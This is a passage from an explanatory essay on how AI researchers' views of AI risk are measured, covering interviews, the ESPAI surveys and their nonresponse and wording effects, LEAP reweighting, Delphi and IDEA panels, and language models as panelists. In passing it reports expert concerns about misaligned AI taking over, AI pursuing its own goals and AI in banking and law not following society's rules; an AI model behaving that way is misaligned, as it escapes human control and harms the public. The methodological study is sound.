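Interviewees can also raise possibilities that the interviewer hasn't thought of. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, but the chance of AI making extreme inequality permanent at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems in banking and law would not follow society's rules, and that people would lose trust in these institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. A survey that asked only about extinction would have missed both concerns. McLean found more opposition to the standard views on AI risk than expected, even among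 people who took the risk seriously.

But opinions are hard to count in a set of conversations. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that the other eight didn't necessarily disagree, because not every interview covered every topic. For a chart of how many breakthroughs human-level AI would need, McLean asked some people directly and inferred the others' answers from "the vibe of the conversation".

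### The semi-structured form

A *semi-structured* interview has a fixed set of core questions but leaves the interviewer free to follow up. McLean used this form, as did Field and colleagues. It can keep most of the benefits of a conversation while making the answers easier to compare, as long as the interviewer sticks to the core questions. McLean changed some of the core questions during the project and didn't always use the same wording.

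The interviewer should read out a definition of AGI and get an answer that uses it before discussing whether a different definition would be better. Otherwise the dates people give for AGI may not refer to the same thing, which is a problem with the dates in Martin Ford's book.

Asking for a number early also helps. AI Impacts asked interviewees for their probability of human extinction by 2100 before discussing the evidence, so the discussion couldn't influence the number. An interviewer could ask again at the end to see how much the conversation had changed their answer.

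Finally, the team should publish full transcripts, including everything the interviewer said. Of Gates's 97 interviewees, 83 agreed to share anonymized transcripts, and Gates's team invited anyone who wanted a more systematic analysis to recode them. Publishing transcripts may be harder with famous researchers, since readers could often recognize them from what they say about their work.

The main drawback of open-ended interviews is the time they take. Gates's interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, or between 65 and 97 hours in total, not counting transcription or coding. Interviewing the thousands of researchers who answer ESPAI would take too long, but a survey team can use a few dozen interviews beforehand to learn which definitions confuse people and which answers are missing from the list.

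## Surveys that start from a full list of researchers

A survey team can invite everyone who meets a written rule instead of letting interviewers choose whom to ask. In 2023, ESPAI invited people who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), so a doctoral student with one paper got the same invitation as the most famous professor on the list. Researchers could still ignore the invitation, and the wording of the questions could still affect their answers.

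### How ESPAI reached 2,778 researchers

Grace and colleagues collected names from the venues' publications and then searched for email addresses. They lost most of the people on their list at a single step, between sending the invitation and getting someone to open the survey:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Authors' names collected | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
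| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 2,778 respondents were 15% of the people with working addresses, which is a fairly normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people will get replies from about 10% of them.

The team wanted replies from researchers with no special interest in the future of AI, so it tested paying respondents. In a pilot, it offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders.

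The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could have learned more, since the email linked to earlier editions of the survey and named some of the organizers. But AI Impacts had tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, and they made no systematic difference to the response rate, though this was not a careful experiment because the team was also changing other parts of the email.

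Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and a computer often chose at random which version of a question they saw. The people who got one version should therefore resemble the people who got another, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about human extinction within 100 years, because the rest got one of two other versions. Some readers have mistaken this for most people skipping the question, but on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

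### What the silent 85% might have said

Of the people who took part, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects in the long run, such as human extinction. From the replies alone, we can only say that the share among all the researchers contacted is between 9%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, and 94%, if they would all have given at least 5%.

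A small minority could look like 58% only if worried researchers were much more likely to reply than others. If their true share were 40%, they would have to be about twice as likely to reply. But if it were just under 50%, they would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely. So the survey is good evidence that many AI researchers see a real danger, and weaker evidence that most do.

A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this kind of bias, because many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and may not have opened the survey. Grace's team had no record of non-respondents' opinions, but it could look up other facts about them, so it compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women responded at 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of it. People working in industry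 were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

A simple formula shows how much a missing group can matter:

error in the average = (group's share of respondents − its share of those invited) × (group's average answer − everyone else's)

Women made up around a tenth of the researchers, so responding at 66% of the overall rate would make them about 7% of respondents. Even if their average estimate of some risk were 20 percentage points lower than men's, this underrepresentation would raise the survey's average by less than one point.

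The shortage of people who had studied in Asia probably makes the survey's forecasts of HLMI slightly too late and its estimates of extinction risk slightly too low. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for people from Europe and North America. The shortage of people from industry seems to matter less, since people in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%.

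The most useful check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the subject before. People who can hardly remember thinking about very advanced AI probably didn't answer a survey out of strong fear of it. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about its effects on society, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. Only 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

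This makes it very unlikely that the 5% arose because worried researchers were more eager to respond. It does less to rule out the opposite bias, from skeptics choosing not to take part. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. If all of them left because they thought the danger negligible, counting them would lower the 58% to 49%. AI Impacts considers this far-fetched, since people could see only the first three pages without answering, and extinction first came up on the third.

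When people declined to take part in the 2024 edition, the team gave them a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it. Two said they declined partly to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from "systemic problems" and toward long-term risks.

### The critics and the reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers on ESPAI's list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without describing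 how it might happen.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that such surveys are mostly answered by people with less email, who tend to be junior, and people eager to have their say. She also pointed out that ESPAI's list leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

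Mitchell is right that senior people reply less, but this seems to have little effect on this result. Of respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000. The share was lower among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field, but 48% of them still reported this substantial a risk.

Her objection to the list is harder to answer. When the survey grew from two venues to six, authors from the original two and those from the four new ones gave HLMI forecasts that differed by only about three months. But the new venues also publish mostly technical research, so this doesn't show what people at an ethics conference would have said.

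Dietterich also complains that most respondents aren't carrying out "a careful risk analysis" and that nobody asks them to justify their answers. He is surely right, since the whole survey took about 15 minutes. This is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker reason to ignore the survey, because a professor who gives a reporter a number over the phone hasn't carried out a risk analysis either. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but argues that governments can't avoid relying on somebody's guesses when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it.

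Some critics distrust the survey because several of its funders are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly sees AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that it could easily find money for this kind of work, so it had little need to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. Half of the respondents also rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction.

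### How much the wording matters

ESPAI asked in two ways when machines would be able to replace people completely. One question was about HLMI, which covers every task, and the other was about the *full automation of labor*, when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance only by 2116. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or even earlier.

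Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this 69-year gap. Before the question about labor, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made it harder to imagine machines doing all of them. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

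Reversing a question also changed the answers. Half of the respondents estimated years for given probabilities ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?"), and the other half estimated probabilities for given years ("How likely is HLMI within 20 years?"). The 50% chance came after 17 years, in 2040, for those who estimated years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for those who estimated probabilities. A journalist who asks "When will it happen?" should therefore expect earlier dates than one who asks "Will it happen by 2045?", even from the same researchers.

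The three versions of the extinction question produced closer answers, but not entirely logical ones. The table also includes the more general question that every respondent got about the effects of HLMI:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
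| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI, if it exists, has extremely bad effects in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row describes just one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control probably helped people imagine how a disaster might happen, and events often seem more likely when they are easier to picture.

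Newspapers also tended to shorten the question. According to Scientific American, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But respondents also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives. AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, since some respondents wrote in other disasters that worried them.

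The largest wording effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public. One group of college graduates answered questions about the risk of extinction in the usual way. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Because the second group received both the examples and the new format, we can't tell which mattered more.

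AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's respondents meant something as small as one in a million when they wrote 5%. Someone who believed the risk was that small, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant almost nothing. This argument is persuasive for AI researchers, who work with numbers every day, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" version of the question on them. Until someone does, the difference between 5% and 1% in these surveys shouldn't carry much weight.

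Wording effects matter less when a survey repeats the same question. The 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The half of respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 were more cautious than the other half, but even they expected a shorter wait than the whole group had in 2022. So we can be fairly confident that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner during the year ChatGPT appeared, even though neither date is reliable.

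### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team drew a smooth curve through each person's three points. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This method could produce 2047 even if no respondent wrote that year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that drawing the curves and averaging them both require judgment calls.

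Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before 2040. But two of the three put the chance below 50%, so the middle researcher's 50% date is after 2040. Both methods are valid, but averaging the forecasts gives more influence to people who are very sure of an early date, while using the middle date leaves out how sure anyone is.

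Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about timing, 206 gave probabilities that fell in later years. The team removed those answers, because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't fall as the years go by. It kept answers of "never" and counted them as 100 million years. This had no real effect on the results, because an answer of "never" adds nothing to the average for 2047, whatever large number replaces it.

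### Later and larger surveys

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round of ESPAI, with 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their opinion of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

Researchers at University College London ran a larger survey, with more than 4,000 respondents, to find out whether public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, represented what AI researchers think. They mostly asked about attitudes instead of predictions, and compared some of the answers with existing polls of the public. The survey usefully complements ESPAI because a researcher can have a firm opinion about how companies should behave without having any idea when AGI will arrive.

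But only 4% of the people they contacted replied. AI Impacts also says the team did not clearly explain how it chose whom to contact, did not appear to report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias, and seems to have discarded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since it is comparing a rival's survey with its own, but these are the right things to ask about. The extra respondents add little precision and do nothing to reduce bias. On an evenly split question, 4,000 random respondents would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for ESPAI's 2,778.

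In a much smaller survey in 2025, Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and power. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

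Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look for the arguments. ESPAI has the same ambiguity, and two tables in its appendix are hard to reconcile. One reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while the other gives a median of only 5% for people who had "thought more".

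Surveys that don't start from a list of people to invite can get very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a slightly altered version of ESPAI's extinction question. Before the event began, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's researchers. Their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5%. Some of this gap could come from the new wording, from two more years of progress in AI, or from having the audience choose ranges instead of writing a number. The audience also came from a different population than ESPAI's researchers. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and human extinction are likely to be more worried than most.

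Newspapers rarely give enough detail to tell which kind of survey they are reporting. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Researchers may have changed their minds in those three years, but the two questions also measure different things, since someone can want companies to slow down their most powerful models while hoping for faster progress in medical AI.

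### LEAP's panel of prominent experts

LEAP also uses a list, but to find prominent people, whereas ESPAI tries to represent everyone who publishes at certain venues. LEAP's organizers built a separate sampling frame for each of four groups: computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry. In all, 339 experts took part.

A panel like this is a good way to learn what prominent experts think. They all answer the same questions with the same definitions, whether or not they come across well on television. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can also check whether a change in the average answer comes from people changing their minds. ESPAI can't easily do this, because it invites a new set of authors for each round.

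But the organizers still had to decide who counts as prominent and how many people to invite from each group. If they had invited twice as many economists, economists would have had more influence on the panel's average. The four groups gave similar forecasts, though, so a different mix would probably not have changed the results much.

The participants were also unrepresentative of the people invited. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned about AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at the top AI laboratories, which build the most advanced systems, compared with 18% of invitees.

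### How reweighting works

Murphy and colleagues corrected for such differences by *reweighting*, which means counting some answers more heavily than others until the respondents match the people invited. Each person's weight is:

weight = group's share of those invited / group's share of respondents

For people with ties to effective altruism this is 14 / 28, or 0.5, so each of them counts as half a person. For everyone else it is 86 / 72, or about 1.19. Suppose the first group gives some disaster an average chance of 30% and everyone else gives it 10%. The plain average is:

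0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 10 = 15.6%

The reweighted average is:

0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 10 = 12.8%

The overrepresented group was twice as common on the panel as it should have been, and its estimates were three times as high as everyone else's, but the correction was less than three percentage points. This helps explain why reweighting barely changed LEAP's real results. Two corrections can also cancel out. If people at the top laboratories expect faster progress than most, giving them more weight would push the forecasts up, while giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism might pull them down.

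Reweighting assumes that the people in a group who replied think like those who didn't. Each participant from a top laboratory gets a weight of 18 / 8, or 2.25, and so also represents more than one colleague who didn't reply. Suppose these participants give rapid progress a 40% chance, while the colleagues who were too busy training the newest models to join would have said 60%. Reweighting increases the influence of the 40% answers, but the result still leaves out the 60% answers.

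It also makes the average depend more on a few people. Eight percent of 339 is about 27 participants, who would represent 18% of the list. If one of them misread a question, the mistake would distort the average more than twice as much as before.

A team can reweight responses only by characteristics it knows about both the people who replied and the people who didn't. It can easily look up employers and citations, but not private opinions. If skeptics ignore the invitation because they find the subject silly, and otherwise resemble their colleagues, reweighting won't reveal that they are missing. Reweighting also can't add people who were never on the list, such as the ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell wanted ESPAI to invite. And it can't fix a badly worded question, because it changes how much each answer counts, not the answer itself.

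## Estimating in rounds with the Delphi and IDEA methods

People who fill in a questionnaire alone never find out that they misread a question, or that a colleague has a good argument they hadn't considered. They might find out in a meeting, but they might also defer to the most senior person there. The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another without knowing who said what.

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe how it usually works in *Scalable Delphi*. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasoning behind unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates in private, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

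Each step limits the influence of status in a different way. Because the first estimates are private, a junior researcher can't copy the professor who would have spoken first in a meeting. The summary omits names, so participants have to judge a famous researcher's argument on its merits, although colleagues may recognize a favorite argument. Revisions are also private, so well-known researchers can quietly abandon positions they have defended for years.

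### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a newer version of Delphi that adds a real discussion and drops the aim of reaching agreement. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recommend inviting anyone who knows enough to understand the questions, so a person doesn't need a senior title to take part. The letters stand for four steps:

- **Investigate.** Everyone researches the questions and gives a private first estimate, before they can defer to anybody else's number.
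- **Discuss.** The group sees all the estimates without names, and a facilitator asks people with high and low answers to explain them. An unknown researcher with an unusual answer gets a hearing, and the professor's estimate looks like any other on the chart.
- **Estimate.** Everyone gives a second estimate in private, so nobody has to concede to a more senior colleague in front of the group.
- **Aggregate.** The organizers average the second estimates, usually counting everyone equally. No chairman gets to announce what the group thinks.

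Participants' status can most easily regain influence during the discussion, especially on a live call where people recognize one another's voices. Organizers can reduce this influence by having people send written comments through the facilitator.

For each quantity, participants in IDEA give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits, as biologists did in Burgman's workshops. Hemming and colleagues let people choose their own level of confidence because earlier research found that this reduces overconfidence.

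But one person may be 60% sure of her range and another 95% sure of his, so the organizers convert every range to an 80% interval before comparing them:

lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / confidence

upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 / confidence

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 40, a best guess of 20 and a confidence of 60%. Her interval has to become wider, because she needs to be surer that it contains the truth:

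lower end = 20 − (20 − 10) × 80 / 60 ≈ 6.7

upper end = 20 + (40 − 20) × 80 / 60 ≈ 46.7

This is a rough rule. If her uncertainty on each side followed half a bell curve, the 80% interval would be wider, at about 4.8 to 50.5. The rule can also produce impossible values. If someone expects 10 starfish, thinks 2 is the fewest plausible, and is 50% confident, the lower end would be −2.8, which the organizers would raise to zero. Hemming and colleagues find that more elaborate methods make little difference to the discussion, and they tell people to correct any converted interval that doesn't match their beliefs.

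SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments, but a facilitator then leads the experts through a discussion until they agree on one probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own opinion. This gives a decision maker one curve with a shared argument behind it. It also gives a senior or stubborn member another chance to sway the result, so much depends on the facilitator. An IDEA group can finish with its members still disagreeing, and the organizers keep a record of each person's answer.

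### Testing IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would become known within months. For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count at a particular reef. Of the 305 people invited, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. They worked by email in eight randomly chosen groups, over about five weeks. The team could score only 13 of the questions, because the method of counting stranded turtles changed partway through.

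Credentials predicted performance poorly. Participants titled professor or doctor showed no clear advantage over the others, nor did people from universities over those from government. People who had advised on the reef before did no better than those who hadn't. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Their 80% intervals contained the truth about 15 percentage points more often, or on roughly two more questions out of 13. But people who had published more were no better calibrated than people who had published less. The team also compared participants on around ten characteristics, so one difference of this size could be due to chance.

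The participants weren't good at picking experts. They named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but men's 80% intervals contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's. Women gave somewhat wider intervals, which are more likely to contain the truth. The most accurate and best-calibrated people in the study had not joined through other participants' recommendations.

Averaging several people's estimates worked better than choosing one person's. On Burgman's error measure, where lower is better, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group scored 0.032. After discussion, the typical individual scored 0.035 and the typical group 0.027. An average of all 58 people scored 0.029, no better than a typical group of five to nine. An organizer who has recruited ten suitable people will probably gain more by improving the questions than by finding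 another fifty people.

Of the 44 participants who revised at least one best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% of the time afterward. Discussion had also helped in Burgman's workshops.

Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, apparently mistaking the question for one about how much of the reef was covered by coral. He corrected this to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. This kind of mistake would have gone uncorrected in a survey with only one round.

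Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so people might have improved just as much if asked to think again on their own. News reports of coral bleaching also spread while the groups were deliberating, and estimates of bleaching tended to rise. A three-month Delphi about AI could have the same problem if a company releases a surprising new model between rounds.

### A Delphi of 272 AI experts

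*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest use of these methods in AI so far. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the study's 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI pursuing goals of its own. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments.

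For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new safeguards against AI. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

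These numbers are less terrifying than they sound because the definition of catastrophe is broad. A risk counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally severe harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. The team first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because existing estimates suggested that some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

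The definition explains much of the difference from other forecasts. LEAP's much lower figure, 2% by 2050, was for an event that kills about a tenth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates for 2030 from tournaments with a similarly strict definition ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Someone could accept those estimates and, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to a cyberattack that costs $100 billion.

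The 18 risks are also hard to combine into a total. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same disaster accounted for all 18, the total chance might be little more than 21.5%. The team didn't ask about the total and warns against inferring that it is high.

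Even the count of 18 is uncertain. The average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it could have fallen below the 10% line. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and only 34 rated environmental harm. If one of them changed an answer from 0% to 100%, the average would rise by about three percentage points. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the line.

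The panel is a larger problem. People could put themselves forward on a public form, but the team also emailed people from a database it had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and approached people through professional networks. The database and the suggestions led to 826 invitations, and 163 of those people completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through the public form or the networks, so the team doesn't know how many people saw those requests and ignored them.

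Participants needed at least two years of relevant work, in most cases directly on AI risk or governance, or three substantial contributions to those subjects. People who think AI is fairly harmless are less likely to spend years studying its harms. Participants also chose which risks to rate, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may be especially worried about the risks they work on. The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

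### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted hacking

Teams have also used IDEA for narrower questions about AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how much a language model would help criminals create malicious software. They started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed without AI. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, they then estimated the chance of success with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

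It was a very small study. The team invited 20 people and nine attended a two-hour online workshop, but two left early and the team discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The participants worked in two separate groups. For the second-hardest exercise, the remaining experts gave these estimates:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
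| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from about 18 points to 25. Group A had concluded that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B had concluded that real hacking is much messier than isolated exercises, so the model would help only a little. Both arguments are reasonable, but each group developed mainly one of them. If the organizers had run only one group, they would have seen near agreement and not known that a second group would reach a very different answer.

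In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated around ten quantities for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage done. They did this for five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates and then revise them after a workshop run by superforecasters.

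The experts' answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%. Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from everyone else's, which makes sense if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously, but others hardly did. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

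Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. This is sensible with nine people, but the method is still useful for finding out why experts disagree. In the earlier workshop, the experts disagreed less about what models could do than about whether hacking exercises resemble real crime. Researchers can investigate that question by testing whether people with access to a model do better at realistic tasks.

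### Language models as panelists

Few people know a lot about both AI and a particular danger, and those who do are busy. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give this shortage as a reason to try language models as estimators. The ransomware study used a model with five invented professional backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can.

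Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure, including the facilitator. To check the panelists' accuracy, they first hid the success rate of one AI system on a set of hacking exercises and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the other systems' results. With two leading models from 2025, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was around five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

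This is impressive, but each panel answered only once in this test, so the results don't show whether feedback and revision helped. The models also relied on being told which AI systems they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the exercises, most of the accuracy disappeared.

The researchers then gave models the same two-round tasks that human panels had done. On the malware question, one model's panel differed from Group A by an average of five points, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. The closeness is encouraging, but the same model would have looked much worse compared with Group B.

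The automated panels are most useful for repeating a study. In the ransomware task, panelists gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied two figures from the instructions, a typical payment of $550,000 and the 30% of victims who pay, to get $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They also reran a 2019 study of melting ice sheets with newer observations, which took much less time than reconvening the original 22 scientists would have. The newer observations lowered one model's estimates of sea-level rise by 11% to 28%.

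### Agreement without new information

When answers converge over several rounds, it is tempting to conclude that the experts are getting closer to the truth. But they may just be moving toward one another. Suppose five experts put a risk at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. They see that the average is 30%, and each moves halfway toward it:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (average − old estimate)

Their answers are now 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The range is half as wide, although nobody has learned anything about the risk itself. If the true value is 45%, the range no longer includes it.

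The experts have still become more accurate as individuals. Their average error has fallen from 17 points to 15, because the people who were furthest off moved the most. But the group's average has stayed at 30%, so anyone relying on it has gained nothing. A study that reports only how much individuals improved can make discussion look more useful than it was.

The Great Barrier Reef study partly fits this pattern. The typical participant improved 67% of the best guesses they changed, but when a group's average changed, it improved only 52% of the time. Six of the eight groups still became slightly more accurate overall, so the discussion probably added some information, though less than the individual results suggest. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of people giving in to the group. Most participants stayed close to their first answers, typically changing only three of their 13 best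 guesses.

Language models seem much more prone to empty agreement. In the ransomware task, panelists running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 points after feedback. Panelists with the same invented background but different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and still differed by 4.4 after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

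The same precautions would help with human panels. Organizers can publish the first-round answers beside the final ones, and ask anyone who changes a number to give the fact or argument that led to the change. They can also run two groups separately, as the malware workshop did, to see whether both reach the same answer.

### People who leave between rounds

Dropout can create false agreement too. Suppose eight people put a risk at 5% and two put it at 40%, for an average of 12%. If the two skip the second round because they think the others will never listen, the average falls to 5% and the panel looks unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind.

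The reef study lost 18 of its 76 participants after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. Their first answers had been about as accurate as everyone else's, which suggests that losing them did little harm. Hemming and colleagues recommend leaving such people out of the final average, partly because they never had the chance to correct misunderstandings. They also recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for losses. In the Delphi on AI risks, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. People disagree strongly about this subject, and frustrated skeptics may be more likely to leave than busy ones, so it is worth reporting the average both with and without those who left.

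### A panel that is biased from the start

Rounds of anonymous feedback can stop a famous person from dominating a panel, but they can't supply opinions that nobody on the panel holds. If an organizer recruits only people who worry about AI, the panelists will read one another's worries, find many of them convincing, and perhaps finish more confident than they began. Anonymity could make this worse by hiding that most of the arguments come from people with similar jobs and friends.

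One remedy is to draw the panel at random from a full list of researchers, as a survey does, and run the rounds with whoever accepts. But getting people to accept is difficult. Most researchers ignored even ESPAI's short, paid survey, and a Delphi study takes several sessions over months, so the people who agree are likely to be even more interested in the subject than those who answer a survey.

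## Scoring experts and weighting them by their record

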